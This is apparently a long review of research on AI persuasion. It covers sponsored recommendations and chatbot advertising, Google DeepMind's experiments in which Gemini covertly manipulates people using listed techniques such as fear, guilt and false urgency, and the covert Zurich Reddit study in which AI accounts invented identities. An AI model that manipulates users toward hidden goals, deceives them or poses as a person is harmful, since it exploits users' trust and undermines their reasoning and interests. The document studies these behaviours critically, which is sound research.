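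People who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds about as often as those who had not. They evidently either learned something new from the explanation or reacted to hearing the experiment described as a study of manipulation. This suggests that a company's customers may resent promotion in a conversation more than on a search page, at least after someone explains it to them.

Because of logistical problems after data collection, Salvi and colleagues paid participants the retail price of the e-books instead of giving them the books. This could not have affected the participants' choices, which they had already made. eBay had awarded Horta Ribeiro a grant for research on the ethics of shopping agents, but the company paid none of the money during the study and had no part in the work.

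People are probably easier to steer when they have little to lose, as when choosing a free book. The experiment also did not measure harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. A reader who took the sponsored thriller got a book that matched the request about as well as the other four.

### Choices that cost money

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a wrong answer. Participants in their online experiment set up a savings plan and picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. One provider charged more for each payment into the fund, and the other took a larger share of the final value. An investor who pays in *x* each period ends with:

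(x − β)(1 − α) × market growth

Here β is the charge on each payment and α is the share taken at the end. There is always a right choice of provider, but finding it takes some work. Suppose provider A charges $1 per payment and 5% at the end, while provider B charges $4 and 1%. A leaves 99 × 0.95 = $94.05 of each $100 payment, and B leaves 96 × 0.99 = $95.04. The market multiplies both amounts by the same number, so B is better whether prices rise or fall. With payments of $50, A would be better, leaving $46.55 against $45.54.

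Researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one provider, chosen at random. Compared with people who had no advice, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one.

In another version, investors learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their decision. A second participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. The chatbot's influence was no weaker, which agrees with the Princeton result on labels. The investors weren't necessarily careless, because people who can't tell which fund is better may still do best to follow advice from someone with a financial interest in their choice, unless they know how often that interest conflicts with their own.

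Greubel and colleagues also paid ordinary people to act as advisers, with a commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. The bank's chatbot raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than these advisers did when promoting the better provider, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Participants who said they worked as financial advisers had more influence than the amateurs but less than the chatbot.

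Chatbots may also lead shoppers to spend more even when nobody has told them to promote anything. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they report that all the chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The steering version increased spending the most, by more than one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget.

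The products that chatbot users bought had no better customer ratings, although ratings are only a rough guide to quality. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the chatbots suggesting well-known brands more often, whereas Amazon's search favours best sellers. In one steering message, a chatbot urged a shopper looking for a black T-shirt to "invest just a bit more" in something that would last. Participants spent more with the chatbots even though they trusted them less than search and found the task harder. In the Princeton experiment, people rated the chat more highly than search, so a chatbot's influence does not seem to depend on whether people enjoy using it.

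### Questions that favour the sponsor

A company could also let sponsors influence the conversation that leads to a recommendation, without letting them influence the recommendation directly. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. For example, a sponsored laptop might have a better battery than its rival but a worse screen. If the assistant asks whether the shopper cares more about battery life or weight, and never mentions the screen, the shopper's honest answer may favour the sponsor.

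In Li's experiment, one model asked a question of this kind and another recommended one of two products without knowing which was sponsored. Over 40 test cases, questions designed to leave out the rival product's advantage raised the share of recommendations for the sponsored product by 30 percentage points, and the recommended products suited shoppers less well. A gentler commercial instruction had no effect. The test was small and used only one recommending model, but it shows that separating adverts from recommendations may not be enough.

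Shoppers may be able to partly protect themselves by asking for a table. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. A follow-up paper, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found that a short request from the user for a table sharply reduced such recommendations in the 12 models it tested. This fits the Princeton finding about flat descriptions, since a table gives every product the same space. A table would not help if the model left out the better product.

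### Adverts in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, the day the second Princeton study started. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see adverts, while the more expensive plans have none. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

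OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's main promise, which it calls answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Adverts carry a label and stay separate from the answer. OpenAI also promises not to show conversations to advertisers or sell them users' data.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT matches adverts to the current topic, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to adverts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model reads the conversation and suggests possible adverts, separately from the system that writes the reply.

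The adverts then compete in an auction, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. Usually in such auctions, the advert with the highest product of bid and relevance score wins, so a company that bids $2 per click with a score of 0.9 (1.8) beats one that bids $3 with a score of 0.5 (1.5). The winner pays the minimum needed to stay ahead, here 1.5 / 0.9 = $1.67 per click.

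Advertisers can buy adverts directly from OpenAI or through intermediaries. OpenAI names the agencies Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP as intermediaries, along with technology companies including Adobe and Criteo. OpenAI's own system decides which adverts appear. Google places adverts from its existing search and shopping campaigns above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft sells adverts in Copilot and likewise describes them as separate from the answers.

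If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's adverts resemble the placement versions of the Princeton experiment, with labels added. Placement alone had little effect in that experiment, so the 61.2% figure is not an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's adverts today.

Some newer products come closer to the persuasion version. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after clicking an advert. In August, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had described the format as an agent for one business that answers questions, recommends products and collects potential customers' details. The promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT, but not an agent that works for the advertiser. Users have at least clicked a labelled advert first, and can presumably return to ChatGPT for a second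 opinion.

Retailers' own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, also fall outside OpenAI's promise, because the company giving the advice sells the products. An agent that buys for a customer would remove even the customer's chance to compare descriptions. Many of the AI buyers in Microsoft's simulated market took the first offer they received.

OpenAI has also changed its advertising rules as the business has grown. At first, it kept adverts away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it had begun to accept some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

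OpenAI is under considerable financial pressure to increase its advertising revenue. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported in May that the company was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year at the end of August, or about $83 million a month. Even if OpenAI had earned that much every month since February, it would have needed nearly $500 million a month from September to reach its 2026 target. OpenAI says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue, and reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of trust, but it gave no figures.

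Outsiders would find it hard to check whether adverts affect an assistant's answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,536 answers to real shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. This style is not evidence of payment, but it would make any future bias more persuasive. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so an auditor would have to repeat each question many times, before and after a company started advertising, to detect a small shift in its favour.

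## Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues studied chatbots with hidden goals in politics, finance and health. Their nine experiments, published in March 2026, involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to move people towards a position that the researchers had chosen. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how often people changed their minds. In political conversations, the model used these techniques more than three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate. People changed their minds only slightly more often, and chance could explain the difference.

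### Harm from the method and harm from the result

The two counts correspond to the process harm and outcome harm that El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished in 2024. In their view, manipulation always does some process harm because it bypasses a person's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm depends on what the person then does, and honest persuasion can also cause it. For example, someone who is given good reasons to eat a healthier diet may go on to develop an eating disorder. A harmful method can also lead to a good result, as a chatbot might use invented cancer statistics to frighten a user into a check-up that finds a treatable illness.

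Outcome harm is hard to predict because it varies from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. A model's method of persuasion is easier to study because researchers can read the model's replies before the company releases it.

Akbulut and colleagues measure the model's use of manipulative methods by propensity, the share of its replies that contain at least one manipulative technique. They use efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is how much more often people change their beliefs or take an action after talking with the model than after reading static cards. If propensity predicted efficacy, a developer could estimate a model's effects from transcripts, without recruiting thousands of people.

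### Two chatbots and a set of cards

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then talked with a version of Gemini that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked with a version that had the covert goal but was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone. Its prompt did not mention the manipulative techniques. Both conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The control group turned over cards that favoured one side.

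Everyone then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

| Subject | What people gave a view on | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | A national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake an extra $1 on the chosen split |
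| Health | Which of two supplements they preferred | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial pack |

(The amounts are for the United States.) The researchers used two measures of belief. They counted a flip if someone who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards crossed the midpoint of 50. They counted a strengthened belief if someone who began at 50, or already leaned the same way as the chatbot or cards, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Someone who started at 60, for example, had to reach 80.

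### The eight techniques

After consulting outside academics, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight techniques from El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list. The examples in this table are invented, and each shows what a chatbot might say to get the user to support facial recognition.

| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "Without these cameras, your next train journey could be your last." |
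| Appeal to guilt | "If a missing child is never found, people who opposed this will share the blame." |
| Othering and maligning | "The only people against it are the ones with something to hide." |
| Doubt about the user's surroundings | "You can't believe what the papers print about wrongful arrests." |
| Doubt about the user's own perception | "You think your street is safe, but you're probably misremembering." |
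| False promise | "Support this and there'll be no more muggings by summer." |
| Pressure to conform | "All your neighbours are in favour. Do you want to be the odd one out?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | "You have to decide today, or the chance is gone for good." |

A second language model, prompted with a few examples, judged whether each reply contained any of the eight. It judged only the political conversations because the researchers had not checked its accuracy on the other subjects.

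The judge was right 94.8% of the time on replies that outside experts had labelled as clear examples or clear non-examples, but only 57.3% of the time on borderline replies. An earlier version of the judge had flagged all of the borderline replies, and two lay raters labelled each one. On a small sample of these, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than with the lay raters, but agreement was very poor in both cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters. It is often unclear whether a reply is giving a fair warning or appealing to fear, for example when it says, truthfully, that facial recognition has put innocent people in jail.

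The judge found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a covert goal. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. Some of the 8.8% may be false alarms, but probably not most of it, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of Gemini's replies to simulated users when Gemini was instructed simply to help them decide. This rate was low even though the judge flagged the two persuading versions at least twice as often in simulated conversations as in real ones.

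These rates are per reply, so the share of conversations with at least one technique was higher. If techniques occurred independently across replies, a conversation with five replies would have an 84% chance (1 − 0.697⁵) of containing at least one with instructions to manipulate, and a 37% chance (1 − 0.912⁵) without them. Techniques probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

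The list also leaves out much that El-Sayed and colleagues count as potentially manipulative, including flattery, false claims of expertise and selective use of facts. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a small experiment with 120 people, found that cues of authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect of the types it tested. A chatbot that relied on fake expertise could therefore score zero on propensity and still be very manipulative.

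### How often people changed their minds

The table gives the percentage of people who showed each outcome. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios compared with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Politics: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Politics: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
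| Politics: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
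| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In politics, both chatbots did significantly better than the cards on everything except donations. In finance, they did significantly better on everything except requests to see an adviser. In health, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on what people did.

The 4.76 for finance is an odds ratio. The share of people who strengthened their belief nearly tripled, from 17% to 49%.

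Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, but much of this ranking comes from the cards. When the chatbot was told to manipulate, beliefs strengthened more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratio is far higher in finance because the cards there had so little effect. The researchers acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference. They wrote the finance cards as analysts' opinions and the health cards as user reviews, with headlines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" Flipped beliefs fit the ranking somewhat better, since 65% of people flipped in finance and 55% in health.

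The oddest result is that people who talked about supplements with the covert-goal chatbot were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. The difference, about 8 percentage points, only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This may be because the chatbot was dull. Participants rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the political version, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The lively reviews from supposed users on the cards may have been more convincing.

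### Whether manipulation helped

The main finding is that how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) does not reliably predict how well they work (efficacy). In the politics experiments, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but none of the four outcomes changed significantly.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described a similar pattern in an earlier study of 610 people in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. However, the study was so small that it could have detected only a large difference.

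Even the much larger 2026 experiments could have missed a useful effect. Suppose a manipulative technique makes an extra 10% of the people who encounter it flip their political belief. By the rough calculation above, 84% of people in one group and 37% in the other encountered such a technique, so the flip rates should differ by about 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 points. The observed difference was about 3.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6, so the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect of this size.

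The instructions also seem to have helped a little. The chatbot told to manipulate did at least as well as the other on all 12 outcomes in the table. The difference was significant for strengthened beliefs in finance and for both belief measures in health. In health, 55% of people flipped with the manipulative chatbot and 41% with the other. But participants also rated the manipulative health chatbot as more knowledgeable and more helpful, so its prompt may have made it more engaging as well as more manipulative. This can't be checked because nobody counted techniques in the health conversations.

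How much a model manipulates in politics is a poor guide to how much it manipulates elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models in 13,590 simulated scenarios, in settings that included sales, debates and bargaining, and found that they had no stable tendency to manipulate and that how much they did so depended on the task.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between individual techniques and outcomes in politics. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that used othering and maligning or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. No technique was significantly associated with signing or donating.

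Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, which would fit the finding from the election experiments that emotional appeals persuaded less than facts. But the model chose when to use each technique, so people's resistance may have prompted these appeals. For example, a chatbot may turn to guilt after its other arguments have failed, and guilt would then appear mostly in conversations that were already going badly. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign techniques at random, for example by adding an appeal to guilt to half of a set of otherwise identical arguments.

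The experiments also lack an honest chatbot for comparison, which they need because efficacy includes the effect of good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as requiring transparent goals, and both versions of Gemini hid theirs. A small gap between the two versions therefore does not show that manipulation adds little to open argument.

A smaller trial came closer to such a comparison. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary financial and emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked with a neutral assistant, some with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, and some with one that also had a set of psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and 13% with the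 neutral one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative chatbot. For the neutral assistant, the paper gives 28% in one place and 36% in another.

The hidden goal clearly had an effect, and the tactics added little to that effect. One reason may be that the tactics also made the chatbot's motive easier to notice. In the financial problems, 29% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who faced the hidden goal alone. But each group had fewer than 40 people, so that difference could be due to chance.

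### India, Britain and the United States

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about politics and health, but more likely to sign, donate, ask for an adviser or pay for a trial. Britain and the United States differed in only five of 12 comparisons. Americans, for instance, were more likely than Britons to strengthen their political beliefs and to donate.

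Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one country may not apply in another, but their test doesn't show that AI manipulation works differently in India. The test pooled all participants in each country, including the third who only read cards, so it would give the same result if Indian participants were simply more willing to donate, whatever they had read or heard. A better test would compare the gap between chatbot and cards across countries. Participants also discussed different political issues: farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and gig workers' rights in India, and public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and facial recognition in the US.

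### Invented funds and small bonuses

To avoid causing real harm, the researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. They also prevented participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look anything up. Outside an experiment, a user who has doubts about a fund can search for it.

None of the choices had a wrong answer. In one, a sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the other tablet took at least an hour and had few side effects. A person who switched from one to the other was not harmed. The experiments therefore measured influence. They measured harmful outcomes only if we assume that a chatbot that can sway a harmless choice could also sway a dangerous one. People might resist more when they have more to lose, or they might be easier to manipulate when ill or frightened.

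Some of the actions are also doubtful signs of manipulation. A cautious person might ask to see a professional adviser after a pushy sales conversation. The $1 finance stake could double or halve. If both were equally likely, it would be worth $1.25 on average, and many people would sensibly accept that bet without any persuasion. By the paper's definition, people staked the bonus on the split they finally chose, so someone who ignored the chatbot's advice and invested anyway would apparently count too. The petition is the clearest behavioural measure, because a signature counted only if it supported the chatbot's side.

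### A company testing its own model

Google DeepMind designed the experiments, ran them and decided what to publish about a Google product. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and the paper includes results unfavourable to the model, such as the 8.8%. In the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) generously calls the work the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring such manipulation "in the real world", but also notes that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

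The experiments tested only one model, so they can't show whether Gemini is unusually manipulative. Outside tests give some reason for concern. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's had become more likely to comply. In *CogManip* (2026), an AI judge scored 13 models for manipulation in longer conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to the model in Google's experiments, was among the four highest scorers. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so a capable model doesn't have to be manipulative.

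Both tests measure what a model will write, and Google's results suggest this is a poor guide to its effect on people. Google has released the materials for its human experiments, so other researchers could run them on several models at once and add an honest chatbot, which the original experiments lacked.

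## The covert Reddit experiment and the ethics of AI persuasion

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in the experiments described so far, had not agreed to take part in a study. They ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters award a delta to a reply that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers reported that their accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human users, but they decided not to publish the study after a public outcry.

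### How the accounts worked

Most of what outsiders know about the design comes from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous summary that the researchers later withdrew. Their software picked new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind of reply came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

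The AI wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a judging model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winning reply for harmful or unethical content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given "informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

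Some accounts used invented life stories to support their arguments. The AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reproduces the moderators' announcement, which lists the personas of a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. All of these had passed the researchers' check.

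Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The account claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 42.9% of them, and appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model does not have, in 64.7%.

The researchers measured success by the share of replies that earned a delta. They also compared each kind of reply with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" were those with at least 30 deltas before that year.

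| Kind of reply | Earned a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | – | – |

### How the moderators, the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, then told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April.

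The university's ethics commission replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning but had no legal power to stop publication. It also thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks and called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

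Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish their results and apologised more fully.

It remains unclear who was responsible. The researchers' summary states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers replaced the values-based arguments in their original plan with personalised ones without consulting the committee again. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds the university's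 claim that the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving the university in September 2024.

### What the withdrawn results can support

The researchers withdrew the study because of the outcry, not because anyone had found an error, so the results may still be informative. But outsiders can't check most of them because, as Jaidka and Ahmed point out, the released comments aren't labeled by model or type of reply.

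Deleted posts are the largest source of uncertainty. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded 583 that were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts had produced none, the success rate would be 70 / 1,061 = 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The AI probably outperformed the average commenter, though perhaps by much less than in the headline figures.

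The average commenter is also a weak baseline. Many people write one quick reply, while the AI chose the best of 16 drafts and skipped posts about recent events. The percentiles are a better comparison because they include experienced users, but those users did not necessarily answer the same posts.

Personalisation added only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. That fits the small gains from personalisation in the British experiments. Fine-tuning on successful comments did worse than the other two methods. Similarly, imitating persuasive conversations barely helped in the British experiments.

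The experiment can't show how much the invented identities contributed, because the researchers did not assign them at random. A delta also doesn't show that someone's view stayed changed. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that the researchers did not screen out trolls or other bots, so the AI may sometimes have persuaded another AI.

The researchers' claim that the accounts blended in is only partly true. They report that users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, but Reddit's spam filters had hidden 21 of the 34 accounts, according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of a 404 Media article.

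### Consent and disclosure

Researchers sometimes experiment on people without asking them. For example, they measure racial discrimination by sending employers applications from invented candidates. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, a study of this kind, defends the deception on the grounds that no honest method would work as well, the subject matters to society, and the harm to participants and others is minimal.

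US rules on waiving consent are similar. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four requirements. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without it, and participants should learn more afterwards where appropriate. These rules did not bind the Zurich team, but they are useful for judging the study. The researchers had a reasonable case that disclosure would have ruined their particular test, and they planned to reveal it later. Their case is much weaker on rights, because they guessed people's ethnicity and politics without permission. Whether the risk was minimal depends partly on who counts as a participant, since a rape survivor who reads an invented account of rape may be harmed without ever having posted an opinion.

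The moderators said they would have refused permission, but that is a poor reason for the researchers not to have asked. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and objected to this experiment because it manipulated people instead of observing them.

Disclosing that a persuader is an AI is a weaker safeguard against persuasion itself than it seems. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants argued with a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade it because they thought its opinion was fixed. The topics included minor ones, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people might resist more on matters they care about.

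Even if disclosure does not make AI less persuasive, it lets people decide whether to talk to a machine at all. When *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) posted comments on YouTube from an openly labelled AI account, one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left the discussion. Disclosure would also have made the Zurich accounts' life stories useless, since readers would have known that a chatbot could not have had experiences such as going to hospital.

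### Reasons, testimony and truth

The researchers had one good argument that they respected people's reasoning. Posters on ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, and many of the AI's replies gave them reasons they could examine. In an example from the researchers' summary, a poster proposes higher pay for teachers of subjects in high demand, and the AI replies that this would make the teacher shortage worse. The poster can assess that argument without knowing who wrote it. One reader of the Retraction Watch article similarly asked why the author should matter when everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym.

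Personal testimony is different because a story from a trauma counsellor is evidence only if the counsellor exists, and people reading it have no way to find out. Another reader wrote that changing your mind online depends on feeling that you're talking to a real person, and that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI comments were widespread.

This is why truthfulness matters even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, as the AI's debates with human experts suggested. If an audience can't tell true claims from false ones, it won't penalize a speaker for lying, so only the speaker's own restraint or an outside check keeps the claims true. Lying also harms honest people, because if readers learn to doubt every account of abuse or illness, real survivors and patients lose credibility. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether ChangeMyView could still serve its purpose if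 users no longer trusted that they were arguing with people. Nobody appears to have measured whether trust in the forum fell.

### The defence of AI persuasion

AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs, so none of this makes it wrong in general. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction from fact-based conversations.

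Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, goes further and argues that most persuasion works by showing people that something is in their interests, and that the easiest way to do this is to find something that really is. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful as Democratic leader in the US Senate by arranging trades. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradeable, so that senators got assignments they valued more and owed him favours in return. Many of them disliked and distrusted him but dealt with him because the trades were good for them.

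This account of bargaining is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat every successful persuader as a manipulator. It explains less about sponsored book sales, where the chatbot's recommendations were on average no better for the reader than the alternatives, or about ChangeMyView, where there was no deal to make.

The fairest comparison is with the persuasion people already accept. Nobody consents individually to a billboard, and political adverts omit inconvenient facts. A truthful, labelled campaign chatbot may treat voters better than many adverts do. But people can recognise an advert, so the Zurich accounts are closer to a campaign worker posing as an ordinary citizen, which most people would also object to.

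Cheap advocacy could also help groups that could never afford much of it. A tenants' association can't pay canvassers £140 an hour, but it could run a small open model like the one the British researchers made about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o. The advantage would shrink once landlords did the same, though both sides would then have a competent advocate. Reaching people is still expensive, so when Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning, they count both getting voters to receive a message and getting them to accept it.

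### Concentration of influence

Companies that own popular chatbots already have an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as an example of what a company could do deliberately and more subtly.

Money may also buy influence through computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead over human experts to how quickly it delivers large amounts of information, and anyone with enough computing power can run many such conversations at once. Open models weaken this argument for now, because the most persuasive model is not always the largest or most expensive.

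Binder's version of the argument is harder to answer because it involves no deception. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find good deals for all of them and take a small share of each. Every deal would give it more information, money and trust, which would help it find the next. Each customer might prefer that no AI become so powerful, but a customer who refused would lose a good deal and barely slow the AI down. The sellers in El and Zou's race to the bottom face the same kind of dilemma. The AI could become this powerful even if it had every customer's consent, was honest with them and respected their reasoning.

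Competition might help customers, since rival AIs would have to leave them a larger share of the gains. Customers could also use their own AIs to compare offers. Binder doubts competition would stay even, because an AI with slightly better deals could use the profits to extend its lead. This is speculation about future systems, and no experiment has tested it.

### The researchers' dilemma

A realistic test of covert persuasion has to deceive people, so a test without deception may miss the danger. Linch calls the Zurich study unethical but, for that reason, more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion won't follow ethical rules either. The moderators preferred OpenAI's approach, which used a downloaded copy of the forum. Linch reports that paid raters in that test put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, well below the figures from the live experiment.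 But the two tests' percentiles measure different things, because the paid raters were judging arguments meant to change other people's minds.

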